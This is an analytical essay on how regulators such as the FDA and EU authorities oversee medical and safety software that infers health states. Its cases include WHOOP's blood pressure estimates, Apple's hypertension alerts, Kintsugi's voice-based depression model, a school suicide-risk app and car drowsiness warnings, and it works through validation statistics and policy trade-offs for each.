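In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to monitor AI devices after sale. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that makers test many AI devices mainly on past records or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict performance in changing conditions. The agency asked what people measure, where the data come from, what should trigger a closer look and what obstacles they face. It was most interested in methods already in wide use. The FDA said it was not proposing any new requirement. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

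Targeted surveillance is one way to decide what should trigger a review. Simple automatic checks run all the time, and more demanding reviews begin only when something changes. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example in which a hospital checks every quarter whether predicted risks match what happened and whether the AUC has fallen in any group of patients. It tests the model again if prevalence shifts by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72. The old version of Epic's model would have been below that AUC threshold at Michigan from the start. For a sepsis alert, a hospital could also have staff review charts after a software update or a jump in alerts, concentrating on unflagged patients who later went to intensive care. That would find missed cases faster than picking charts at random, but the results would need adjusting before they could be used to calculate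 overall sensitivity.

Even a targeted system needs someone to pay for it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* observes that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated, and that monitoring is "rarely funded and even more rarely mandated". Hospitals hold the diagnoses and treatment records, and only they can ask a nurse why an alert went unanswered. But small hospitals have few cases and are unlikely to employ anyone to analyse them. The maker has the software and many customers, so it could spread the cost across them and reach 137 cases in days, but it also has a commercial reason not to look too hard for drift.

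The ImmunoScore order makes the manufacturer responsible for monitoring, so Prenosis presumably has to recover the cost through its prices and persuade hospitals to share their data. Hospitals can do this without handing over patient records. In the 2026 study of Epic's model, each health system analysed its own patients and the researchers combined only the results. A regulator could require manufacturers to organize such analyses every few months, with an outside group choosing the definition of sepsis and publishing the figures for each hospital. Epic could probably do this more cheaply than anyone else, because it supplies the record system to the hospitals that use its model.

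## WHOOP's blood pressure estimates and intended-use claims

Some software that infers a medical measurement also reaches consumers without FDA review. In May 2025 the fitness wristband company WHOOP launched Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning. Two months later the FDA told WHOOP that it was selling an unauthorized medical device. WHOOP refused to withdraw the feature. The agency relaxed its policy in January 2026 and closed the case in June, after WHOOP changed the feature's display and labelling.

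The wristband shines light into the skin and measures how the returning light changes with each heartbeat. While the wearer sleeps, it records the shape of the pulse wave, the heart rate and the heart rate variability (how much the time between beats varies). A model uses these data and the wearer's demographic details to estimate systolic pressure (when the heart beats) and diastolic pressure (when it rests). New users first had to enter one reading from an ordinary blood pressure cuff to calibrate the feature. On its launch page, WHOOP reported that it had trained and validated the model on more than 11,000 users and 32,000 sleep sessions, but gave no figure for the average error. WHOOP said the feature's purpose was to help users understand how blood pressure affects sleep, recovery and performance, but acknowledged that these effects were "not well understood or widely studied".

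### The dispute in 2025

The FDA spoke with WHOOP twice in May 2025, and WHOOP made clear that it would keep selling the feature. In its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, the FDA argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing hypertension (high blood pressure), and that a product providing one is therefore intended for diagnosis, whatever its label says. The FDA pointed out that it had already cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention hypertension.

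The FDA also cited WHOOP's design and marketing. The app displayed the estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range, and the website listed the feature among its "medical-grade" insights. Some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, which the FDA took as evidence that WHOOP's disclaimers didn't work.

Finally, the FDA argued that the feature was not low-risk. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so a person who has it may trust a normal reading from the wristband. If a doctor's cuff then shows high pressure, the doctor may blame nerves, because some people's blood pressure rises only in a clinic. Treatment could come late or never, and untreated hypertension can lead to a stroke or heart attack.

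WHOOP's *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* replied that the feature was a wellness tool, citing the 21st Century Cures Act's exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software. It also argued that members should have access to data about their own bodies. A notice from WHOOP to members added that the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy. That was true, but WHOOP had not submitted the feature for a review that would have examined its accuracy. In August, Bloomberg's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that the company would not disable the tool.

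Weeks before the letter, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy told Congress that he would like all Americans to use wearables, and he named WHOOP among them (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025, *Blood Pressure Rising*). WHOOP also bypassed the FDA and appealed to Kennedy, according to *WHOOP, There It Is* (Karow, 2026), a commentary by a medical device consultant who criticizes both sides. Nothing public shows that Kennedy's support or WHOOP's appeal influenced the agency.

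### The January 2026 policy

The FDA's general wellness policy goes further than the exclusion in the Cures Act. The agency does not intend to examine whether a low-risk wellness product is legally a device or, if it is one, to enforce the rules on premarket review, labelling, quality systems or incident reports. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, explained how the policy applies to non-invasive sensors that estimate body measurements, including blood pressure. One of its examples of an acceptable product is a wristband that assesses activity and recovery and uses a light sensor to estimate blood pressure. Officials called this a clarification, but Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a law firm's analysis, more accurately describes it as a departure from the FDA's position of mid-2025.

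The guidance sets six conditions for such products. FDA's *Closeout Letter* (17 June 2026) credits changes WHOOP made to the product and its labelling but does not list them. The table therefore relies on Karow, WHOOP's statement to MedTech Dive, and a later, undated version of WHOOP's product page, *Blood Pressure Insights*.

| Condition | WHOOP's feature in mid-2025 | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
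| Non-invasive and not implanted | A light sensor on the wrist | None needed |
| No technology that could endanger people without specific controls | The same sensor | None needed |
| Not intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease | A disclaimer, but also a coloured gauge with a target range | New boundaries on the dial, so that it does not seem to classify blood pressure clinically; labelling for "general wellness purposes only" |
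| Not intended to replace an authorized device | Marketing that promised "medical-grade" insights | WHOOP stopped using the phrase for this feature |
| No prompt to take specific clinical action | Not an issue in the warning letter | None known |
| Validation of any values that mimic clinical ones | Internal comparison with cuff readings | Three cuff readings for calibration instead of one; still no error figures on the product page |

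WHOOP described its modifications as "purely visual", according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*. The extra calibration readings should reduce the effect of one unusual reading, but nothing else suggests that the estimates became more accurate. If the wristband wrongly shows normal blood pressure for a person with hypertension, that person is still at risk of the false reassurance that the FDA described in 2025. But the agency no longer treats such an error as a safety risk if the maker avoids medical claims and has validated the values.

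In the closeout letter, the FDA also did not accept WHOOP's position that the feature is not a medical device. It wrote only that it "does not intend to enforce" device requirements for the feature "as modified". This is enforcement discretion, which the FDA could later withdraw without any change in the law.

The guidance requires validation because a blood pressure of 118 over 76 looks the same whether it comes from a cuff or a wristband. But at a town hall on the guidance, an FDA official said there are "no specific requirements for validation". Makers can test their own products. The agency encourages them to publish the results and may ask for a summary if they don't. By contrast, the FDA has drafted detailed recommendations on clinical testing for makers that seek clearance for cuffless monitors.

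The choice of test is particularly important for a product that users calibrate with a cuff. Software that simply repeated the calibration reading every morning would look accurate in a test soon after calibration, because most people's resting pressure changes little in a few days. But it would completely miss a rise in systolic pressure from 120 to 140 over the following year. WHOOP's model uses far more information, but only a test that includes people whose blood pressure has changed since calibration can show how well it tracks such a rise. In an undated article, *Blood Pressure Insights for Performance, Sleep, and Recovery*, WHOOP acknowledged that nobody had independently validated the feature.

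### Apple's hypertension notification

Apple sought clearance for a similar inference. Its feature uses the Apple Watch's light sensor to look for signs of hypertension but does not display a blood pressure reading. A model scores the pulse signals, and if the pattern of scores over 30 days suggests hypertension, the user is notified that they may have it. The FDA cleared the feature through 510(k) on 11 September 2025 for adults aged 22 and over who have no diagnosis of hypertension and are not pregnant.

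The predicate was Viz HCM, software that helps clinicians find an unrelated disease of the heart muscle in electrocardiograms. Equivalence to such a different product is almost no evidence that a watch can detect hypertension, so the useful evidence came from Apple's own study. It enrolled 2,229 people with no previous diagnosis, who wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home with an FDA-cleared monitor. Apple analysed the 1,863 who provided at least 15 days of usable data. A person counted as having hypertension if their average was at least 130 systolic or 80 diastolic.

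Sensitivity was 41.2% (95% confidence interval 37.2% to 45.3%) and specificity was 92.3% (90.6% to 93.7%). For more severe hypertension, sensitivity rose to 53.7%. Both main results met goals that Apple had set in advance. Japan's device regulator, the PMDA, gives those goals as 30% for sensitivity and 90% for specificity.

The FDA's summary also gives a positive predictive value of 70.9%, assuming that 31.4% of users have hypertension. The next table compares that group with one in which 10% have it, using the same sensitivity and specificity.

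| Of 10,000 users | 31.4% have hypertension | 10% have hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Correct notifications | 1,294 | 412 |
| Missed cases | 1,846 | 588 |
| Wrong notifications | 528 | 693 |
| Share of notifications that are right | 71% | 37% |

These figures are approximate because accuracy differed between groups. After adjustment for other characteristics, sensitivity was about 31% lower in relative terms in people under 60 than in older people, and specificity was 9% higher. Younger users would therefore get fewer wrong notifications than the right-hand column shows, but the feature would miss more of their cases.

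A wrong notification does little harm, because Apple (2026) recommends that users who receive one measure their blood pressure with a cuff for seven days and show the results to a health professional. Missed cases are the bigger concern. In the first group, about 23% of the people who get no notification still have hypertension, compared with 31.4% of the group as a whole. Not getting a notification is therefore only slightly reassuring, and the labelling warns users that they may still have hypertension.

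Apple also tested longer use of the feature in a two-year study, where specificity over six separate 30-day periods was 86.4% among 187 people without hypertension. If false alarms occurred at random, with a 7.7% chance in each period, only about 62% of people would have none in six periods. The software apparently misclassifies the same people's pulse signals repeatedly, and most of those who got a false alarm got it in the first month.

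The results by skin tone are especially relevant because pulse oximeters, which use similar sensors, can overestimate oxygen on dark skin. Sensitivity was 1.11 times as high on lighter skin as on darker skin. The confidence interval ran from 0.84 to 1.47, so the study found no clear difference but could not rule out a substantial one. WHOOP's product pages give no results by skin tone.

The public evidence does not show whether WHOOP's estimates are more or less useful than Apple's notifications. WHOOP's feature does give users a more precise answer, and anyone can look up the threshold for hypertension and compare their morning estimate with it.

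### Should the maker's claims decide?

Karow thinks the FDA's original theory went too far. If any measurement that can help diagnose a disease is inherently medical, then a bathroom scale is a medical device, because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. The exclusion Congress created for wellness software would then cover very little. Karow also sees little harm in letting people with hypertension look at an estimate, since they would probably seek proper testing if they saw warning signs.

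The scale is a good counterexample to the FDA's reasoning, but it measures weight directly, and its owner can check it with a dumbbell. WHOOP's Blood Pressure Insights infers pressure from other signals, and users can check it only with a cuff, which the feature is supposed to spare them from using every day. Karow's point about warning signs also applies only when the estimate is too high, because someone whose estimate is falsely normal sees no warning sign.

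A policy based on claims does spare many harmless products. If a running watch overestimates someone's fitness, they may have a bad race. Requiring a clinical study for every such feature would take some off the market and make others more expensive, with little gain in safety. Apple could afford a study of more than 2,000 people, but a small company with a sleep tracker may not be able to.

WHOOP's argument about access to data is weaker. A user has a strong claim to see the light signals the wristband recorded, but a blood pressure estimate is the company's interpretation of those signals, and the user's interest is in knowing how often it is wrong. Publishing the validation results would serve that interest without removing the feature.

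FDA Commissioner Marty Makary defended the new policy more broadly, telling Fox Business that companies whose products are "simply providing information" can do so without FDA regulation. But a sepsis alert and Apple's notification also only provide information. The danger of a diagnostic product nearly always comes from what people do, or fail to do, when its information is wrong.

### Avoiding review by telling users less

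At the town hall, the FDA official said that a wellness product may notify users at a clinical threshold, such as a resting heart rate of 100 beats per minute, an accepted threshold for tachycardia (an abnormally fast heartbeat), provided that the message does not state the number or name the condition. The message also must not use colours or sounds that mark the result as abnormal. The official's example of an acceptable message told users that their resting heart rate had been high and that they should check with their doctor if this was unexpected.

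The same algorithm could therefore be a regulated device or a wellness product, depending on whether users are told what it may have found. A similar message about blood pressure might serve nearly the same purpose as Apple's notification without a comparable study. The FDA could object that such a message amounts to screening for a disease, which the guidance does not allow, but the agency would have to infer that purpose from the product's design and marketing.

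How people use a product matters less, since a maker does not give an authorized device a new intended use merely by knowing that people use it in another way. In WHOOP's case, the FDA cited users with hypertension as evidence that the disclaimers were ineffective, but Karow objects that the agency did not say how many there were or how it knew. A regulator could answer that objection by requiring makers to survey their users. If a third of them used the estimates to decide whether to see a doctor, the maker would struggle to argue that the feature was only for wellness.

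WHOOP's sales practices also blur the distinction. It offers blood pressure estimates only in its most expensive membership, alongside a heart-rhythm feature that the FDA has cleared. Karow considers this the most damning evidence against the company, because it encourages customers to think of the two as equally medical. The bundle cost $359 a year in August 2026, and customers could pay from tax-advantaged health accounts, according to Washenko (2026), in *Why would you pay $359 for the most expensive Whoop membership?*

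By November 2026, a WHOOP affiliate had joined a Medicare programme for older patients with conditions such as high blood pressure (Health Data Management, *WHOOP says its most engaged members are 65 or older*, 2026). Medicare ties payments to results, which can include patients' blood pressure, so the affiliate has a reason to measure it accurately. WHOOP still describes Blood Pressure Insights as a wellness feature, and the article does not say that clinicians in the programme rely on it. But patients who joined because of their blood pressure will find it hard to treat a daily estimate as only fitness information.

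### Stress, recovery and readiness scores

In its 2025 reply, WHOOP pointed out that Americans already use recovery scores, stress scores and heart rate variability to understand their wellness. The new guidance explicitly protects such products. It lists stress management and sleep management as wellness purposes, and says makers may relate body measurements to "stress, recovery, or similar wellness domains".

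These scores are harder to test than blood pressure estimates. WHOOP's recovery score draws on heart rate variability, which the company measures mainly during sleep, according to a WHOOP (2023) document for researchers. Investigators can check heart rate variability against an electrocardiogram, but no instrument measures recovery itself the way a cuff measures blood pressure. A company could still test whether a low score predicts slower reactions or worse performance the next day. However, the guidance makes validation a condition only for values that mimic clinical ones, and a recovery score of 43% does not resemble any number a doctor uses. A company can therefore face fewer demands for evidence by replacing a measurement that users could check with a score like this one.

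This matters little while the score stays with the user, and it can also be harmless when someone else sees it. According to Health Data Management, the swimmer Michael Phelps said a coach and trainer used WHOOP data to adjust his training on days when his recovery seemed low. They knew Phelps well and could ask him how training felt, and a mistake probably led to nothing worse than an easy session.

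An employer that assigns shifts by readiness score, or an insurer that sets premiums by stress score, may know nothing about the person except that number. Someone who sleeps badly because of a new baby, or whose heart rate variability is naturally low, could lose pay or be charged more despite being healthy and fit for work. They would also have trouble disputing the score, because there is no accepted test of recovery that could prove it wrong.

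The wellness guidance does not mention employers or insurers. Its risk test covers "users and other persons", but the result depends on whether the product is invasive, is implanted, or uses technology that is physically dangerous without specific controls. A wristband passes whether its score goes to the wearer or to the wearer's manager. The town hall official noted that other agencies' privacy rules may apply to the data, but those rules govern who may see a score and do not establish whether it is accurate.

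The FDA's stricter 2025 theory would not have solved this problem either, because it depended on the close link between blood pressure and a recognized disease, and ordinary tiredness or stress has no such link. A dashboard designed for managers would be good evidence that the score is meant for employment decisions, but that is not a medical purpose. A requirement to prove the score accurate enough for such decisions would probably have to come from employment or insurance law.

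## Kintsugi's attempt to certify depression detection from voice

Unlike recovery, depression has several accepted tests, but none is reliable enough to make a good reference standard. Kintsugi, a startup founded in Berkeley, California, in 2019, spent about four years preparing to ask the FDA to authorize software that detects signs of depression in a person's voice. The company closed in February 2026 without an authorization and released its models for anyone to use.

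The software ran in the background of a telehealth visit or a care manager's phone call. It analysed about 20 seconds of the patient's speech and cued the clinician to ask further questions, according to *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, slides that founder Grace Chang presented to the FDA's advisers in November 2025. *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, BiotechHunter's copy of a trial registry entry, describes the planned product as a screening tool for moderate to severe depression in patients aged 22 and over. Only care providers licensed to screen for depression would use the tool, and it would not replace their usual assessment.

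People in a depressive episode tend to speak more slowly, hesitate more and pause for longer. Kintsugi trained a neural network to find such patterns in recordings but did not disclose which features its predictions depend on. Chang told Axios that how people speak matters, not what they say (*New AI tools are helping doctors screen for mental health conditions*, 2023).

### The 2025 study

The main published evidence is *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in a peer-reviewed family medicine journal. Three of its five authors worked for Kintsugi and held shares in it. The researchers recruited adults in the US and Canada through social media and paid them $5 each. Participants recorded themselves answering "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds and completed the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9), which asks how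 often a person has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and the researchers counted 10 or more as moderate to severe depression.

After exclusions, 14,898 people remained. The team trained the software on 10,442 of them and tested it on the other 4,456. For 920 of those (21%), the prediction was too uncertain to report, so the software recommended further evaluation. Among the other 3,536, sensitivity was 71.3% (95% confidence interval 69.0% to 73.5%) and specificity was 73.5% (71.5% to 75.5%).

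These figures leave out the 920 participants who got no result. If depression was as common among them as among the rest, the software flagged only about 57% of all the participants whose questionnaires indicated depression. A clinic could avoid missing those cases by giving the questionnaire to anyone without a result, but the software would not have saved it any work on those patients.

About 69% of the participants flagged by Kintsugi's software had scores indicating depression, largely because about 45% of all participants did. In a clinic where 10% of patients have depression, only about 23% of flags would be correct. Of 10,000 such patients with a result, the software would correctly flag 713 and wrongly flag 2,385.

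The software also missed a larger share of depressed men than of depressed women, with a sensitivity of 59.3% in men and 74.0% in women. Specificity was higher in men, at 83.9% compared with 68.9% in women. Mazur and colleagues note that only 27% of the training group were men. They suggest that such software may learn to treat a masculine voice as a sign of good mental health, because depression is less common in men.

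The training and test groups were a 70:30 split of one sample, according to *Mazur Supplemental Materials* (2025), so this was not an external validation. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviewed 68 studies with a median of 104 participants. Only two had tested their findings on independent data, and only three had recorded people passively in daily life, which is closer to how Kintsugi's product would work than recording an answer to a set question.

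*Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026), a later paper by Kintsugi's former machine-learning team, reports that the model the company released reached 71% sensitivity and specificity on about 5,000 people, again measured against PHQ-9 scores. The model gave everyone a result, so it was probably somewhat better than the earlier version, but it was also trained on data from more than twice as many people.

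The same paper casts doubt on Chang's claim that how people speak is what matters. Participants talked about subjects such as a favourite holiday or sport. A model given only transcripts reached 68.3%, and an early model given only the audio reached 67.5%. Combining the two gave about 70%. The words were therefore about as informative as the voice, even when people were not discussing their health. The company had avoided transcription for privacy reasons.

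### What counts as depression?

In the IDx-DR trial, expert readers checked the software's results against better photographs of the same eyes. Depression has no comparable visible sign to photograph, so a study has to rely on what patients report or what a clinician concludes from talking to them.

A questionnaire is quick, but people can exaggerate or conceal their symptoms, as *The applicability of the Beck Depression Inventory and Hamilton Depression Scale* notes. *Estimating Depressive Symptom Class from Voice* gives the example of patients who answer inaccurately to protect their salary or career. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. The median score in Kintsugi's test group was 9, so many participants were probably within a point or two of being classified the other way.

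Relying on self-reports also weakened one of the main arguments for the product. Kintsugi's *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, the description published with the released model, notes that older adults tend to under-report mental health symptoms, which is a good reason to want a more objective test. But Kintsugi used questionnaire answers to label its training recordings, so if an older man denied his symptoms, the software was trained to treat his voice as healthy.

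Mazur and colleagues put the PHQ-9's own sensitivity and specificity at 88% each, and acknowledge that a clinician's interview remains the reference standard. Suppose the software detects only what the questionnaire detects, and its errors are otherwise unrelated to the patient's true condition. Its sensitivity against the interview would then be:

0.88 × 71.3% + 0.12 × 26.5% = 66%

By the same reasoning, specificity would be 68%, and at 10% prevalence about 19% of the people flagged would have depression, compared with 45% for the questionnaire alone. The software could do better if it detects depression that people do not report, but only a comparison with clinical interviews could show that.

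Kintsugi's pivotal study was meant to support its application. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* describes a plan to enrol up to 1,000 English-speaking adults and compare the software's output with a diagnosis from the SCID-5, a structured interview in which a clinician works through the criteria in the standard American manual of mental disorders. Chang said each interview took an hour and a half to two hours.

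Clinicians can still disagree after a long interview. Chang told the FDA's advisers that the SCID-5 has a kappa of only 0.28, according to the transcript, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chang argued that even a perfect model would score only about 75% against such a standard.

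The arithmetic is roughly right. If half of the participants are depressed, two clinicians would agree by chance 50% of the time, and a kappa of 0.28 means they agree 64% of the time. If their errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, each clinician is right about 76% of the time. A flawless machine scored against one clinician would therefore appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of 76%, and a machine that was right 90% of the time would appear to be right 71% of the time.

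Chang gave no source for the 0.28, and agreement in the study may have been better because structured interviews are meant to make clinicians more consistent. A low kappa is also a reason to improve the standard, for example by having three clinicians judge each participant independently and using the majority decision. Three such clinicians would be right about 86% of the time. Three full interviews per person would be expensive, but participants had to agree to video recording, so extra clinicians could have watched the first interview. That would improve accuracy less, because all three would be judging the same answers.

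*Kintsugi Voice Device Study*, the ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry for an earlier pilot with 132 participants, lists conditions that may give a "false signal" of depression or anxiety, including Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis and stroke. The pilot excluded people who had them. The pivotal study excluded anyone who had ever had a stroke, as well as heavy smokers and people whose speech was impaired by a voice disorder. These exclusions reduce confounding, but the results would not cover many older patients, and software analyzing a phone call cannot identify those patients unless someone supplies their medical history.

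Chang's slides described the product as "language-agnostic", but the description of the released model restricts it to English and warns of possible bias by accent. The restriction is better supported. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) reports that speech markers of depression often fail to carry over between distant languages, particularly between tonal languages such as Chinese and non-tonal ones such as English. There is still little research on the question. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) had test groups of only 23 English speakers and 10 Mandarin speakers, and the two groups also differed in their ages and interviews.

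### Did Kintsugi ever apply?

Kintsugi planned to use the De Novo route because no similar product could serve as a predicate. A company can ask the FDA for advice before applying, through a pre-submission. Chang's slides list four pre-submissions, each with a one-hour meeting.

| Year | What Kintsugi and the FDA discussed |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The De Novo route; what should count as the true diagnosis |
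| 2023 | The intended use; the true diagnosis again; pilot results; the design of the pivotal study |
| 2024 | The minimum sensitivity and specificity; the statistical plan; how to adjudicate diagnoses |
| 2025 | Usefulness to clinicians; the design of studies on precision and on how people use the product |

Accounts of what happened next conflict. AI Directory (2026) dates the closure to 11 February and blames delays in FDA clearance. In *4 Years in Limbo*, a newsletter on failed startups, Nico writes of nearly four years "waiting for clearance". Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) says the company never got to file its De Novo request. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, sells help with such applications and admits it does not know what happened in private.

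Chang's statements are ambiguous. In November 2025 she called the pivotal study "upcoming" but also said it was "being submitted". In her closing letter, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, she says only that the company "navigated the rigorous path" of De Novo clearance. Hart (2026) interviewed her for The Verge article *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* and reported that the money ran out while the company was waiting for its "final submission".

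Kintsugi most likely never filed an application with the FDA. All four of its documented contacts with the agency were meetings to prepare one, and the last was still about how to design further studies. The pivotal study began only in March 2025, with its main data due by the end of October, and the registry still listed it as recruiting around the time the company closed. Registry entries are often out of date, but no first-hand document records a filed request or a refusal.

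Chang's complaint about slow advice is still reasonable. She called the process "thoughtful and rigorous, but long", with feedback cycles of a hundred days or more. Four cycles of that length would take at least 13 months. She told Hart that much of the time was spent teaching the agency about AI, and federal government shutdowns caused further delay. A startup that must pay engineers while it waits for an answer about study design can run out of money through no fault of its own.

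Nico says Kintsugi had raised $28 million, spent over $16 million on the FDA process and needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish. Innolitics puts the usual cost of a De Novo at about $5 million. Neither gives a breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the $16 million went to clinical studies and how much to salaries during the wait.

Chang also argued that the FDA should compare the product with current practice, in which about 4% of primary care visits include depression screening. She said screening would increase 15-fold even if the software gave no result for 35% of patients. The table assumes 10,000 patients, 10% of them depressed, with sensitivity and specificity both at 75% for the voice tool and 88% for the questionnaire.

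| | Questionnaire for 4% of patients | Voice tool, with a result for 65% | Questionnaire for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 35 | 488 | 880 |
| Wrong flags | 43 | 1,463 | 1,080 |

The voice tool finds about 14 times as many cases as current practice. That is a strong argument for using it if a wrong flag leads only to a nine-question questionnaire. Giving everyone the questionnaire would find still more cases with fewer wrong flags, but clinics have had that option for years and seldom use it.

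The assumed 75% is the weak point. Chang said in her slides that "the science is ready", but she gave no results from the pivotal study there or in her testimony. The published accuracy figures came from a comparison with self-reports, and nobody had shown that the cue led clinicians to treat more people who needed treatment. Chang's evidence of benefit came from one behavioural health business that had used the software across a few hundred visits. She said the business also used it to compare how quickly different therapists' patients improved. That use differs from screening, and a study that measured each person once could not have validated it.

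Innolitics proposes letting companies sell such products with less initial evidence if they commit to collecting more afterwards. That could have kept Kintsugi in business, and it would have produced data from real calls. But the follow-up would face the same problem with the reference standard. Few clinics could spare a clinician for two-hour interviews with a sample of patients, including those the software had not flagged. A quicker check would probably rely on the PHQ-9 again.

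Innolitics and Nico note that Kintsugi could have sold a version of its software as a wellness product. That would have brought in revenue years earlier, but customers would have known much less about how often it was wrong.

### The models after the closure

Kintsugi published the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, under a licence that lets others adapt and reuse it. In the accompanying description, the company lists research, clinical decision support and continuous monitoring as intended uses and warns against diagnosis without clinical oversight, but nothing in the software enforces the warning. *DAM TFLite Dynamic-Range Quantized Weights*, also on Hugging Face, is an outside developer's conversion of the model to about a quarter of its size, so that it can run on a phone or similar device. The developer checked that it gave the same severity ratings as the original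 on 20 recordings, and states that this was not a clinical validation.

Hart said employers or insurers might use the model without the usual healthcare safeguards. Chang replied that the organizations with the most to gain from misusing the model also face the highest barriers to deploying it, and that underuse is the more realistic risk. She may be right about large insurers, which have lawyers and regulators to consider. But any company that already records its staff's calls faces a low technical barrier. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees were depressed, the model would correctly flag about 71 of them and wrongly flag about 261 of the other 900.

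A company that sells a depression screening tool built on the released model is still selling a medical device, subject to device law. It would also struggle to get the tool authorized, because open-source releases often lack the training and testing records that regulators expect, as Nicholas Cummins, who studies speech analysis at King's College London, told Hart. An employer that runs the model on its own recordings sells nothing and makes no medical claim, so the FDA would be unlikely to hear of it.

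Kintsugi could not share the recordings, but it published the model's scores alongside participants' questionnaire results and demographic details. One clear advantage of openness is that researchers with recordings of clinical interviews can now run the external validation that the company never published.

### An app for suicide risk in Cincinnati schools

Clarigent Health, founded in 2018 near Cincinnati, Ohio, got its software into use much faster than Kintsugi did. Its app, Clairity, transcribed and analysed counselling sessions to assess a young person's risk of suicide. More than 80 schools in the area used it, according to the Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* (2025). The company also offered assessments by the app's talking owl for $180. Nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that a regulator examined Clairity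 before schools adopted it.

The Enquirer obtained records from 65 school districts and interviewed clinicians who knew the app. None of the schools that used it had data showing it helped prevent suicide. A 2023 study found that the AI could identify signs of poor mental health, but Clarigent paid for the study, and the company's employees and consultants were among the authors. The newspaper found no independent evidence for the claim. The county's juvenile court tried the app for two years and then dropped it because of technical problems.

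The lack of data does not prove that Clairity failed. Suicide is rare enough that no single school could have detected a reduction. But schools could have checked how often the app's result matched the judgment of clinicians who had not seen it, and whether the app missed students staff already knew were at risk. These checks would have been especially useful for students of colour, because Clarigent had trained the AI on the language of a mostly white population.

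Two months after the investigation, Clarigent's office was empty and its website was offline. The Cincinnati schools had used Clairity on children, and some experts told the Enquirer that the parents may have consented without fully understanding the risks. Kintsugi also failed, but its model's error rate is published and others can test the model.

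## Driver drowsiness warnings under EU vehicle law

EU law requires almost every new car, van, truck and bus to have a drowsiness warning, which uses software to judge whether the driver is falling asleep. Before selling a model, the maker must show evidence that the system works, whereas Cincinnati schools could adopt Clairity without any regulator examining it first. The maker needs a certificate called type approval from a national approval authority, which relies on a technical service, an organization that carries out tests for it.

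The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets out the detailed requirements and cites fatigue as a factor in 10% to 25% of road crashes in the EU. The requirements have applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Vehicles that cannot exceed 70 km/h are exempt.

### How a car infers drowsiness

An alert driver constantly makes tiny steering corrections. A drowsy driver makes fewer of them, lets the car drift, and then corrects with a large, fast movement. Software can detect this from how often the steering wheel changes direction and how much the car's position in the lane varies. Volvo's system, the first in a production car, used a forward-facing camera to track lane position, according to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*. Many later systems relied mainly on steering, often combined with journey length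 and time of day.

Other systems monitor the driver's eyes. *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) describes one that uses an infrared camera above the car's central screen to track blinking and eye closure. The warning gets stronger the longer the eyes stay shut and the larger the share of time they are shut. It starts with one beep and advice to take a break, and ends with beeping that continues until the eyes open.

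Steering analysis and eye-tracking cameras both detect drowsiness indirectly. A gusty crosswind could make an alert driver's steering look drowsy, and sunglasses or glare can hide the eyes from a camera. The EU regulation requires the system to analyse how the vehicle is driven and allows measurements of the driver's body only as an addition. The system must also work without biometric information such as facial recognition, so a maker can comply without pointing a camera at the driver. But since July 2026, a separate EU rule has required all new vehicles to warn distracted drivers, and detecting distraction needs such a camera.

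### What the maker must show

The regulation measures drowsiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate their own state from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Description | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | From "extremely alert" to "neither alert nor sleepy" | No warning |
| 6 | Some signs of sleepiness | No warning |
| 7 | Sleepy, no effort to keep awake | The maker may choose to warn |
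| 8 | Sleepy, some effort to keep awake | A warning |
| 9 | Very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep | A warning |

The maker runs the test itself, in a simulator or on a road with a safety backup such as a second driver. The test needs at least 10 participants who had no part in developing the system, the same minimum that the FDA's 2013 guidance recommends for pulse oximeters. They drive until they become sleepy and rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. The regulation recommends muting the warnings so that they do not wake anyone before the next rating.

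A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher, but a missing warning usually counts as an error only if the driver reaches 8. This combination makes systems look better than they are, although it makes sense to credit early warnings. Suppose 12 of 20 drivers reach level 8, and the system warns six of them. The other eight peak at level 7, and it warns four. The system has warned half the drivers in each group, but under the counting rules it has ten correct warnings and only six misses, because the four unwarned drivers at level 7 are left out. Its official sensitivity is therefore 62.5%.

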